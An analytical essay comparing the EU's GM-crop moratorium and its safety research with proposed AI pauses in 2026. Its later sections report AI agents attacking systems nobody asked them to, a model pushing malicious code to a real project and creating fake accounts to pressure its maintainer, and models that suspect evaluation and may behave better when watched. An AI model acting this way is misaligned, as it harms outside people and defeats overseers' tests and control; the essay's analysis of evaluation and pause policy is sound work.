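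Legislators wrote the rule on antibiotic resistance genes before the EU projects on the transfer of such genes had finished, although this rule looks more like a response to science. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) required governments to phase out those genes that "may have adverse effects on human health and the environment", by the end of 2004 in products on sale and by the end of 2008 in field trials. The two projects, GMOBILITY and TRANSBAC, finished in 2003 and 2005, and the ENTRANSFOOD network also classified the genes after the rule was written.

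Public demand is the best explanation for the labelling and traceability laws. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2015)176* (2015), a review of how the EU decides on GMOs, explains that food needs a label if it contains GMOs or is made from them. Oil from GM soybeans therefore needs a label even if it is identical to ordinary oil. No feeding trial could show that such a label was necessary, because its purpose is to tell shoppers how the food was produced. Five governments demanded these laws in 1999 as their condition for resuming approvals.

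Trade pressure cannot explain the content of the labelling laws. Ministers agreed on them in December 2002, five months before the United States and Canada started their case at the WTO. Scott reported in *US reacts to EU GMO rules* that American officials disliked the laws and said they would not be enough to settle the US complaint.

The US complaint may have had more influence on the return of approvals. The American trade office, USTR, suggested in *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2006) that the EU had approved a few products "perhaps in response" to it. The Commission authorised Bt11 sweet corn a year after the case began, which fits that explanation, but the new labelling rules had also taken effect a month before the authorisation. CORDIS's *Commissioners regret US GMO complaint as 'politically unhelpful'* reports that European commissioners publicly rejected the pressure.

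The usual explanation for EFSA's creation is the food scares of the 1990s, above all BSE. GM crops played little part, and the law that created EFSA covers food of every kind. But EFSA made scientific evidence a more regular part of GM decisions, because one permanent body now assessed the applications.

### The national bans and the WTO ruling

In December 2003 the Commission asked the governments that had banned approved GM crops to reconsider. Austria and Greece sent more information to support their bans. EFSA concluded in July 2004 that this information did not invalidate the original risk assessments. The Commission then proposed that Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg lift eight bans on five crops.

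On 24 June 2005 environment ministers rejected all eight Commission proposals by a qualified majority. Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005), a reprint of the Commission's statement, calls this the first qualified majority against any Commission proposal on GMOs. A qualified majority then required 232 of 321 votes. The five countries with bans had 84, so at least 148 of the votes against the proposals must have come from governments whose own bans were not in question.

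On the same day, the ministers failed to agree on whether to allow imports of MON 863, an insect-resistant maize. Ten governments voted in favour, twelve voted against and three abstained. Ministers could form a majority for letting countries decide for themselves much more easily than for a common view of any product.

Governments also reacted to a possible sign of harm in the MON 863 application. In September 2004, three days before a committee was due to vote, the German authorities circulated a new evaluation of a rat study from the company's application. The committee postponed the vote and EFSA looked at the study again. EFSA found no reason to change its favourable opinion, but there was still no majority when the committee voted.

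The WTO panel reported in September 2006. According to a one-page summary, *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. It also found that none of the national bans before it was based on a proper risk assessment.

WTO rules allow a country to restrict a product provisionally when there is too little evidence to assess its risks. The panel that ruled on the bans saw no sign of such a shortage, because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed these crops and found them safe enough to approve. A government that wanted to keep a ban therefore needed a risk assessment that supported it. The growth of safety evidence had removed one legal justification for precaution, but this evidence came mostly from companies' applications and the official assessments of them, not from the EU's research programmes.

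The American account goes further than the ruling. The US Trade Representative's office wrote that the moratorium was not based on scientific evidence, but the WTO panel rejected the claim that it broke the WTO's rules on scientific evidence. The panel treated the moratorium as a decision to delay approvals, which those rules do not cover, and found fault only with the delay. It did not rule on whether GM crops are safe.

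In February 2008 the EU told the WTO that its talks with the three complaining countries were going well (WTO 2008). The national bans continued, however. Austria's was the only ban on MON 810 maize before the ministers in 2005, but by 2015 nine countries had used the safeguard clause against this maize.

### Votes on food and feed

After 2004, applications followed much the same path as before, except that EFSA now gave the scientific opinion. If the national experts deadlocked, ministers held a second vote. From 2011, an appeal committee of national representatives usually held that vote instead.

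The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) lists 66 votes on GM food and feed at this second stage between 2004 and early 2015, none of which produced a qualified majority for or against approval. The table counts countries without weighting their votes.

| Years | Votes | More countries in favour | Equal numbers | More countries against |
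|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2007–2013 | 41 | 37 | 2 | 2 |
| 2014 to early 2015 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The failed vote that came closest to passing was in 2011, when 1507, an insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant maize from the American company Pioneer, received 251 of the 255 votes it needed. Deadlock is unusual in other areas of EU policy. In 2012 national experts voted 1,946 times on the Commission's draft measures of all kinds and failed to reach an opinion only 82 times.

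Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2015), in *EU Member States’ Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops*, studied 61 votes by the expert committee and 57 by ministers or the appeal committee. They found one qualified majority, in the expert committee. A European Parliament summary says, almost correctly, that there had never been one.

Smart and colleagues also tested what best predicted a country's vote. On a scale from 0 (no explanatory power) to 1 (a perfect fit), their statistical model scored 0.44 when it used only the country's identity. Adding the year, the type of crop, its new trait, its intended use and where its developer was based raised the score only to 0.47. Austria and Croatia voted against every crop at the second stage, while the Netherlands voted for every one.

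The study cannot show whether governments ignored safety evidence, because an application reached a vote only after a favourable EFSA opinion. Governments that voted the same way on crops that EFSA considered safe might have voted differently on one that it considered dangerous.

When governments deadlocked, the Commission made the decision and followed EFSA's advice. In November 2014 the appeal committee split over MON 88302, a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape, with ten countries in favour and twelve against. The Commission approved it for import in April 2015, according to a European Ombudsman decision on a later complaint. By 2015 the EU had approved 61 GM crops for import and processing, according to Smart and colleagues.

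Since 2011 the law has allowed the European Commission to approve a product after a deadlock, but no longer required it to. The Commission nevertheless argued in 2015 that it could not postpone decisions indefinitely or find a lawful reason to refuse a product that EFSA considered safe. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, disliked this position and wanted the majority view of elected governments to have "at least the same weight as scientific advice".

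European farmers also depend on these imports. In 2013 the EU imported more than 60 per cent of its plant protein. Most of this was soy for animal feed, and most came from countries where nearly all soy is GM. Feed made without GM soy cost about €40 a tonne more under long-term contracts. A government could vote against an import to please its voters while expecting the Commission to approve it anyway, so its vote may not reflect its view of the risk.

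Deadlocks continued after 2015. Agence Europe reported one among experts from the 28 member states over a GM soybean and the renewal of a GM maize authorisation.

### Votes on cultivation

Governments were much less willing to let farmers grow GM crops. The table shows the main votes. The data for 2017 come from Alan Matthews's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (capreform.eu, 2017), and the rest come from the Commission's review.

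| Year | Crop | Who voted | Countries in the EU | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | MON 810 maize | Expert committee | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| 2007 | Amflora potato | Ministers | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| 2009 | 1507 and Bt11 maize | Expert committee | 27 | 6 | 12 |
| 2014 | 1507 maize | Ministers, informally | 28 | 5 | 19 |
| 2017 | 1507 maize | Expert committee | 28 | 8 | 13 |

A qualified majority of EU member states backed MON 810 in 1998, before most of the research on Bt maize had been published. Similar crops had far less support after another decade of research.

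More EU governments supported importing 1507 maize than growing it. In 2011 seventeen countries voted to approve it for food and feed. In 2014 only five supported growing it, so at least twelve of the seventeen did not. Growing a crop raises questions that importing its grain does not, such as the effect of pollen on butterflies. EFSA had assessed those too, and had repeatedly concluded since 2005 that growing 1507 would not harm health or the environment.

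Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell 1507 maize for cultivation. It won two court cases against the Commission for failing to follow the approval procedure, the second in 2013, but the application was still undecided in January 2017.

The Amflora potato, which the German company BASF had modified to make starch for industry, got further. Ministers deadlocked on it, and the Commission approved it for cultivation in March 2010. BASF stopped selling it in Europe two years later. In December 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the approval because the Commission had relied on a new EFSA opinion without sending the revised draft decision back to the member states' committees. The court did not find the potato unsafe.

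The EU authorised four GM crops for cultivation between 1990 and 2015. The Commission's 2015 review counts only three, but its 2005 statement lists Bt-176, T25 and MON 810 as approved for growing, and Amflora was the fourth. By 2015 only MON 810 was still approved. Farmers grew it on 148,660 hectares in 2013, more than nine tenths of them in Spain. This was about 1.5 per cent of the EU's maize area. Smart and colleagues count 115 GM crops approved for cultivation in the United States by 2014.

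### The 2015 opt-out

In March 2015 the EU adopted Directive 2015/412, which lets national governments ban the cultivation of GM crops on all or part of their territory for "compelling reasons" other than the health and environmental risks that EFSA assesses. Before this, a government that wanted to ban an approved crop had to claim that the crop was risky. That gave governments a motive to present economic or political objections as scientific ones, and may explain why some bans stayed in place despite many unfavourable reviews of the evidence for them.

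The Commission had proposed the change in 2010. In 2015 it gave as its reason that governments' objections were "most often not based on scientific considerations". The Commission approved crops on EFSA's advice, so it had an interest in saying this, but governments' behaviour supports the claim. By January 2017, nineteen of them had used the new law to keep three GM maize varieties out of all or part of their territory.

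The Commission also hoped that countries with an opt-out would stop blocking approval for others. Matthews compared the votes on 1507 and found only partial signs of this. Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania moved from opposing its cultivation in 2014 to supporting it in 2017. Croatia, Malta and Slovakia moved from opposition to abstention, while Sweden moved towards opposition.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because ministers voted in 2014 and national experts in 2017. In the previous expert vote on 1507, in 2009, six countries were in favour and twelve against. In 2017, after the opt-out was introduced, 1507 had two more supporters than in 2009 and at least as many opponents, although the EU also had one more member.

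The experts voted on Bt11 and the renewal of MON 810 at the same meeting. DW reported that more countries opposed the renewal than supported it, but too few to block it. In its statement *GMO cultivation* (2017), Greens/EFA, a parliamentary group that opposes the crops, called on the Commission to withdraw the proposals because they lacked even a simple majority.

### Gene editing and the 2026 regulation

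The 2001 directive exempts older forms of mutagenesis, such as exposing seed to radiation. Breeders hoped the exemption would also cover gene editing. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it does not apply to mutagenesis techniques that appeared or were mostly developed after the directive was adopted. Gene-edited plants therefore came under the full GMO rules. The judges were interpreting an exemption and did not have to decide whether any particular plant was dangerous.

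In November 2019 the member states asked the Commission to study the consequences. The Commission reported in 2021 that the GMO rules did not suit some gene-edited plants. It argued that full risk assessment could be disproportionate given the existing safety evidence. The rules were also hard to enforce, because laboratories cannot always tell an edited plant from one with a natural mutation. The Commission proposed a new law in 2023, and Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025.

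The European Parliament and Council's Regulation 2026/1388, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*, became law on 17 June 2026. It covers plants that breeders have altered by changing their DNA at chosen points or by adding genes from plants they could interbreed with. The European Commission says the new rules will apply from 17 July 2028 and the old ones remain in force until then.

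Plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding belong to category 1. The regulation limits the size and number of the changes they may contain, and allows more changes in species with more copies of each chromosome. Once authorities confirm that a plant meets these criteria, the law treats it much like a conventional plant. Sellers must label the seed but not the food. Organic farmers may not use these plants for now.

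All other plants covered by the regulation belong to category 2 and stay under GMO law, with some lighter requirements. The evidence a company must supply varies with the plant, and authorities can waive environmental monitoring if they have good reason. Approvals normally become permanent after their first renewal. The changes to monitoring and renewal loosen two of the 2001 safeguards, but only for plants made with new genomic techniques. Governments can still use the 2015 law to ban cultivation of category 2 plants.

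Scientific advice influenced the details of the regulation. For example, a plant does not qualify for category 1 if breeders have rearranged pieces of genes into new combinations, because EFSA had concluded in 2012 and 2022 that such plants can pose new hazards.

Herbicide-tolerant plants and plants that make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1 either. The reasons given in the regulation's preamble are that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, and that insecticidal crops can harm pollinators and other useful insects. Scientists had studied similar concerns in the British farm-scale trials and the work on monarchs and lacewings. But the preamble does not cite that research, and EUbusiness reports that Parliament requested the exclusions.

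The reasoning behind the herbicide exclusion is also incomplete. According to the preamble, the problems can arise "regardless of the breeding technique", but the rule applies only to plants made with new techniques. A conventionally bred crop that tolerates the same weedkiller does not need GMO approval.

### Did governments ignore the evidence?

The national bans and the votes on cultivation are the strongest evidence that political decisions in the EU did not follow the research. Scientific committees, and later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), reviewed the bans and found nothing new to justify them, but ministers upheld all of them. In the votes on cultivation, support for growing Bt maize fell as studies of it accumulated. The EU also still requires 90-day feeding studies that EFSA often considers unnecessary.

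Imports do not fit this account. The Commission approved dozens of GM crops for food and feed, each time based on a favourable scientific opinion. Governments could have blocked any of these approvals with a qualified majority, but never did. They also responded to evidence that suggested harm, as when they postponed the vote on MON 863. Many governments seem to have waited when there were signs of possible harm, without being persuaded to approve a crop when there were none.

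### Signs of slow influence

A more favourable view is that research changed the rules gradually, through expert advice. The 2026 regulation relies on safety evidence to justify lighter rules for some plants, and the WTO panel rejected precautionary bans because adequate evidence existed. The American government also quoted European research in its campaign against the moratorium. Times Higher Education's *Biotech Crops* (2006), a reprint of an American trade statement, cites the Commission's research department as finding that GM crops pose no greater risk than conventional ones.

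Some votes also shifted in the expected direction, towards approval. In 2004, six countries voted for the herbicide-tolerant rapeseed GT73 and fourteen against; in 2014, fourteen voted for it and eleven against. The two votes may not have covered the same uses, and the EU had three more members by 2014, but the general trend was clear. Smart and colleagues found that the odds of a country voting yes rose by about 13 per cent a year, after allowing for differences between countries.

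Research is a doubtful cause of the changes in voting, because support should have grown gradually if evidence had slowly persuaded governments. No vote before 2007 had more countries in favour than against, but all four votes in 2007 did. The last eight votes on the Commission's list, from late 2014 and early 2015, all had more countries against, although no major study had just shown these crops to be harmful. Dependence on imported feed, elections and changes of government could all have affected the totals.

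The 2026 regulation also fits poorly with the research done during the moratorium. Most of that work tested transgenic crops, which carry genes from unrelated species. The new law keeps these crops under the old rules because the added gene might bring specific risks, and according to its preamble there is "no indication" that those rules need to change. The law greatly eases the rules for edited plants, which have a much shorter history on farms, but not for the crops scientists had studied longest. Legislators therefore did not simply put into law the 2010 conclusion of the Commission's editors that GMOs in general were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants.

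This time legislators could point to benefits as well as evidence of safety, which helped the case for edited plants. The law's preamble mentions climate change, food security and competitiveness, and the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents the law as a way to reduce farmers' dependence on imports.

### Obstacles other than safety

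The remaining explanation is that the research addressed safety, which was not the main obstacle to approvals. The conditions governments had set for resuming approvals were mostly laws on labelling, liability and coexistence. Once the EU let countries refuse GM crops without claiming a risk, nineteen did so in less than two years.

Smart and colleagues cite a study by Mühlböck and Tosun, which found that a country's vote was related to public fear of GMOs, the importance of farming as an employer, the share of organic farming and the ideology of the responsible minister's party. More safety research, such as the studies on rats or butterflies, would not change the last three factors.

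Public fear differs from the other reasons for opposing a crop because much of it is about safety. A government that considered a crop safe might still oppose it because voters thought it unsafe. Research could have influenced such a government by changing voters' minds, but few people heard of it and support for GM food kept falling. Some opposition also continued after countries gained the right to opt out. In 2017, thirteen countries voted against letting anyone in the EU grow 1507 maize, although each could have banned it at home. Some may have worried about harm beyond their borders or wanted to be seen voting no.

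The British farm-scale trials are the clearest case of research addressing an obstacle that a government had named in advance. Even so, the favourable result for maize was not enough to bring Chardon LL to market.

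## What the case implies for evidence produced during an AI pause

Some people debating whether to pause developing advanced AI have used Europe's halt on GM crops as a precedent. A historical analogy like this can support only some kinds of conclusion. A single case can disprove a general claim, such as that enough good safety research will always end a halt. It can also show how something comes about, such as how poor sales prospects lead companies to give up field trials. It cannot show how likely the same outcome is with AI. The EU, British and Swiss halts are also not three independent cases, because they concerned the same technology in overlapping years, and Greenpeace campaigned in all three.

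### How the GM case entered the AI debate

In 2023, Charlie Harrison made a detailed comparison of GM crops and AI to find out whether protests could bring about a US-led pause in AI development. He spent 70 to 80 hours reading about GM crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only about ten hours on the lessons for AI. He concluded that protests had helped to cause the EU moratorium, but that an AI pause was unlikely soon because the protesters had few political allies. Harrison disclosed that he had joined AI protests. He studied how the halt began, but not the safety research done during it.

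He also compared GM crops with other technologies that societies had restrained, such as CFCs and nuclear power, spending a few hours on each. He estimated that protests had raised the probability of the EU moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. In his first version he treated the moratorium as certain once the protests took place, but he changed the definition after a reader pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain. The estimate is still a personal judgement, because nobody can observe a Europe without the protests.

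Some of Harrison's evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, he cites a rise in opposition to GM food in Greece from 51 to 81 per cent, but those percentages leave out the many people who gave mixed or incomplete answers.

He chose GM crops partly because neither they nor AI had produced a "warning shot", an event that reveals a potential for large-scale harm. That similarity has since weakened. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so people can still disagree about how much it reveals.

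One of Harrison's readers thought GM crops were the wrong model because politicians had responded to public fears. He preferred the agreements that protect the ozone layer, in which policy followed a scientific consensus.

Matthew Barnett has warned that an AI pause could become indefinite. The Swiss ban on GM crops, which voters approved for five years and which is now due to last 25, is an example of what he fears, though his warning does not depend on GM crops. Supporters of a pause have replied that any workable system would let a developer prove a model safe and go ahead, so the dispute is about who has to prove what. The EU had such a system for GM crops, yet applications with favourable scientific opinions still waited for years. Letting AI developers submit evidence of safety would therefore do little good unless someone were required to decide on it.

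### The AI pauses of late 2026 and what would end them

In late 2026, a "pause" can mean anything from a short delay at one company to a worldwide ban. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It also wanted to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he does not regard the delay as that kind of pause.

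Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be busy with later stages anyway. Another replied that someone would expose the company if such a public statement were a cover for racing ahead.

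Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an AI Futures Project forecast that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which his team thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that such waits would postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent.

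Others want much more. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, wants a pause until alignment and security have improved a great deal. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a legal prohibition. More than 60 organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

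The 1,386 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they did not ask for a halt.

There has also been a completed pause, though it covered testing rather than model development. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute paused its riskiest tests and named the changes it would make before resuming them.

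| Pause or proposal | What it covers | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next frontier model | The company's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security, in January at the earliest |
| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | Better filters against misuse |
| AI Security Institute's pause | Its riskiest hacking tests | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests |
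| AI Futures Project's plan | AI research and development | An international slowdown deal, or failed talks and a China determined to race |
| Christiano's proposal | AI development | Alignment and security in a much better place |

The AI Futures Project's overall goal is to prevent dangerously powerful AI until developers know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. Like Christiano's condition, this is a general aim with no way to measure whether it has been met. Seven EU governments made a similar promise in 1999, to authorise no GMO until it was shown to have no adverse effect. Anthropic's condition is no more exact, because the company decides for itself whether the condition is met. Of the conditions in the table, only the institute's are a list of tasks that someone can complete.

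### Whether fixed conditions would let evidence end a halt

The GM case gives only limited support for fixing the conditions for ending an AI pause in advance. The rules on who decides, and on whether they may add conditions later, seem to have mattered at least as much as a test agreed beforehand. No government named a finding in 1999 that would restart EU approvals. Approvals of GM imports resumed because the Commission had the legal power to decide when ministers were deadlocked, not because of any finding or agreed safety test. In Britain, the government and the industry agreed in advance on the question that the farm-scale trials would answer. GM maize did well in the trials, but Bayer still withdrew it after the government added further demands.

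The AI Security Institute's pause is a more encouraging example. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) records that the institute committed to the three changes in August, made them and resumed most testing about eight weeks later. But this was an easy case, because the institute set its own conditions, did not need a hostile government's vote and had to complete tasks rather than prove that something was safe.

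A safety condition for an AI model could also be exact. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a model takes unauthorised actions in fewer than one run in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the probability of seeing none in n independent runs would be

0.999ⁿ

If a model fails once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing no failures falls below 5 per cent at about 3,000 runs. A regulator could therefore ask for 3,000 clean runs on realistic tasks. Forty-three clean runs, the number in the institute's test, would rule out only failure rates above about 7 per cent. Even one failure in 1,000 may be too many for a model that people use millions of times, so the regulator would have to choose an acceptable failure rate as well as a test.

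Publishing the test in advance would let a developer train a model on similar tasks until it passed, without making it safer in other situations. GM regulators hardly faced this problem. It would be better to set the acceptable failure rate and choose the examiner beforehand but keep the tasks secret, though the developer would then have to trust the examiner.

Lifland and his colleagues doubt that regulators can yet judge models one by one. They agree that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but expect disputes over which ones are dangerous because the science of risk assessment is immature. For now they see more promise in limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials can measure computing power without deciding whether a model is safe. But officials would still need a rule for raising the limit, and would then have to decide what evidence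 should count.

### Research under a halt

EU field trials fell by more than three quarters even though the moratorium did not cover them, because companies saw little prospect of selling the crops. An AI pause could shrink safety research in the same way if companies fund that research from income they expect from new models. Anthropic's short delay has had the opposite effect so far, since the company moved staff towards safety and still sells its existing models. A halt of several years might strain budgets for safety teams as well as for new models. The GM case is a reason to secure public funding before such a halt, but it cannot show how AI investors would react.

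Some safety research is dangerous, so a pause can stop it directly. During its pause, the AI Security Institute could not run its riskiest hacking tests. The institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during AI development, before release. A rule that stopped companies from running powerful new models at all would prevent some accidents, but also some of the experiments that reveal how the models fail. This problem was easier for EU governments, because scientists could plant a GM crop in a small plot, keep it away from other fields and destroy it afterwards.

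Amodei thinks the value of extra time depends on the models available to study. In September, he wrote that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He compared alignment research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying in depth, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

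Someone could always use this argument to postpone a pause, because later models will be more informative still. Supporters of an immediate halt can argue that researchers already have plenty to work on, since current models fail in ways that nobody knows how to prevent reliably. Their opponents can reply that fixes for these models may not work on stronger ones, just as testing insect-resistant maize teaches researchers little about a drought-tolerant crop. The GM record can't settle this disagreement, because GM crops did not become more capable with each generation.

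### Who produces the evidence

Companies ran most of the safety tests on their own GM crops, and participants in discussion groups suspected the motives of both industry and governments. AI has the same problem. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting companies set the pace of AI, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. A company in that position gains from rules that its competitors find harder to meet, which is a good reason to want someone else to check its claims, even if Amodei's argument is right.

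Amodei proposes that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. That is more access than regulators had for most GM crops, when they read dossiers written by the companies. His proposal is closer to the British farm-scale trials, whose steering committee included ecologists from the bodies that had warned about the crops.

Independent evidence may still persuade few people. Support for GM food kept falling even though Europeans trusted the university scientists who did much of the EU's research. The GM case therefore only partly supports the idea that safety research failed to persuade people because they distrusted its source.

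Persuading the public could matter less for an AI pause than it did for GM crops, depending on who ends the pause. GM crops needed willing buyers as well as approval, while Anthropic can end its own delay without asking anyone. A moratorium imposed by law would be more like the GM case, because elected politicians would have to defend the decision to lift it.

How much checking a company's evidence needs also depends on whether the evidence serves the company's interests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the Mythos 5 incident, so its report of nine bad runs out of 43 is fairly credible. A company's finding that its next model is safe needs more checking.

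### Studies that find a real problem

The farm-scale trials and the monarch research found real differences between crops because they measured the effect in dispute under realistic conditions. The AI Security Institute's discovery was partly luck. It was testing how well Mythos 5 could break into computer systems, and the test happened to give the model the means to affect people outside the test.

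Mythos 5 had often produced reasoning that treated the people it was attacking as simulated, so it may merely have been confused about what was real. The follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), was better designed to examine this possibility. It recreated the test in a simulation and also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm real people. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered yes, so confusion cannot explain all of its behaviour. The study found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

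Findings like these had quick consequences. The institute paused its tests, and after the attack by OpenAI's agents, Amodei decided that AI companies should slow down. EU governments also reacted faster to possible harm than to reassurance, for example when they postponed the vote on MON 863 maize. If AI policy works the same way, research during a pause will extend it more easily than end it. Opponents can call this a bias against new technology, but supporters can reply that a demonstrated failure is stronger evidence than a test that finds no problem, especially when the test is new.

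### Differences between GM and AI evidence

Most GM studies found no harm, and the argument was about whether scientists had looked hard enough, whereas AI researchers keep finding failures. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) states that "Alignment is not solved". Governments ignored reassuring results on GM crops, but that lesson does not apply directly to AI, where few results have been as reassuring. Continuing an AI pause because safety results are bad would not repeat the EU's refusal to grow crops that its own advisers considered safe.

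GM researchers also had more settled methods. Toxicologists had guidelines on how many rats to use, and ecologists could calculate in advance how many fields they needed. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many techniques for monitoring AI as new and their limits as poorly understood. This makes an AI test that finds no problem harder to interpret. It matters less when a test does find one, because researchers can recognise that a model has attacked a real software project without a mature method.

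A maize plant cannot notice that scientists are testing it. The AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, clean results reveal little about how it behaves at work. Suppose that it suspects a test in a share a of runs and always behaves well in those. Of n clean runs, only

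(1 − a) × n

are then informative. The table shows the highest failure rate in unsuspected runs that 1,000 clean runs would leave plausible, using the same 5 per cent threshold as before.

| Runs in which suspicion guarantees good behaviour | Informative runs out of 1,000 | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Above 0.3% |
| 43% | 570 | Above 0.5% |
| 96% | 40 | Above 7% |

The last row is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may behave no differently as a result. The middle figure comes from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model's internal signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But a choice shaped by that awareness is not necessarily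 safer, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour.

This uncertainty already affects how people interpret apparent progress. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Awareness of a test is a stronger reason to doubt good results than bad ones, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated.

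Time also matters more for AI, because new models come out so often. Farmers still plant maize with the same MON 810 insertion that the EU approved in 1998, so studies of it accumulate. Anthropic released new models in September, October and November 2026. A study as long as the two-year rat study of NK603 maize would span many generations of AI models, and even a 90-day feeding trial lasts more than twice as long as a six-week delay. A longer pause could help by giving researchers time to finish studying the same models.

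Rivals could also end an AI halt for reasons unrelated to evidence. The EU could refuse to grow GM maize without worrying that American farmers would gain a dangerous power. Amodei says leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. Under Lifland's plan, development would resume if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

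### The best replies of each side

Opponents of a pause can point out that EU governments kept adding demands and that the Swiss parliament extended its ban five times. They can add that waiting would do more harm with AI. European consumers lost little by going without GM food, but Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a needless delay could lead to many deaths. If his forecast is even partly right, applying Europe's permanent caution about maize to AI would be a serious mistake.

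Supporters of a pause can reply that waiting too long is easier to correct than acting too early. A government can still approve a safe crop after a delay, and most of the benefits of AI would still be available after a pause, but a government that allows an uncontrollable AI system may not be able to undo the mistake. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down does not remove the danger and the driver has to stop. The comparison assumes that the danger is close and catastrophic. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, while Lifland and his colleagues expect that to take many years of slowdown, and the history of GM crops cannot show which of them is right.

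Commercial pressure is another reason for supporters to doubt that an AI pause would last as long as the GM halt. European shoppers were not asking for GM food, whereas AI companies have customers, investors and competitors pushing them to continue. An AI pause may be more likely to end too early than too late, although a pause written into law would be harder to end than one a company chose for itself.

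The disagreement is sharpest over conditions that nobody can yet meet. Opponents argue that if no existing test can show a powerful model to be safe, a pause until someone proves it safe amounts to a ban. Supporters answer that companies should not build the model yet precisely because no such test exists. An expiry date is a possible compromise, though the Swiss ban has had one since 2005 and is still in force. For the date to matter, lawmakers would have to decide in advance what happens if, when it arrives, researchers have found neither a serious danger nor good evidence of safety.
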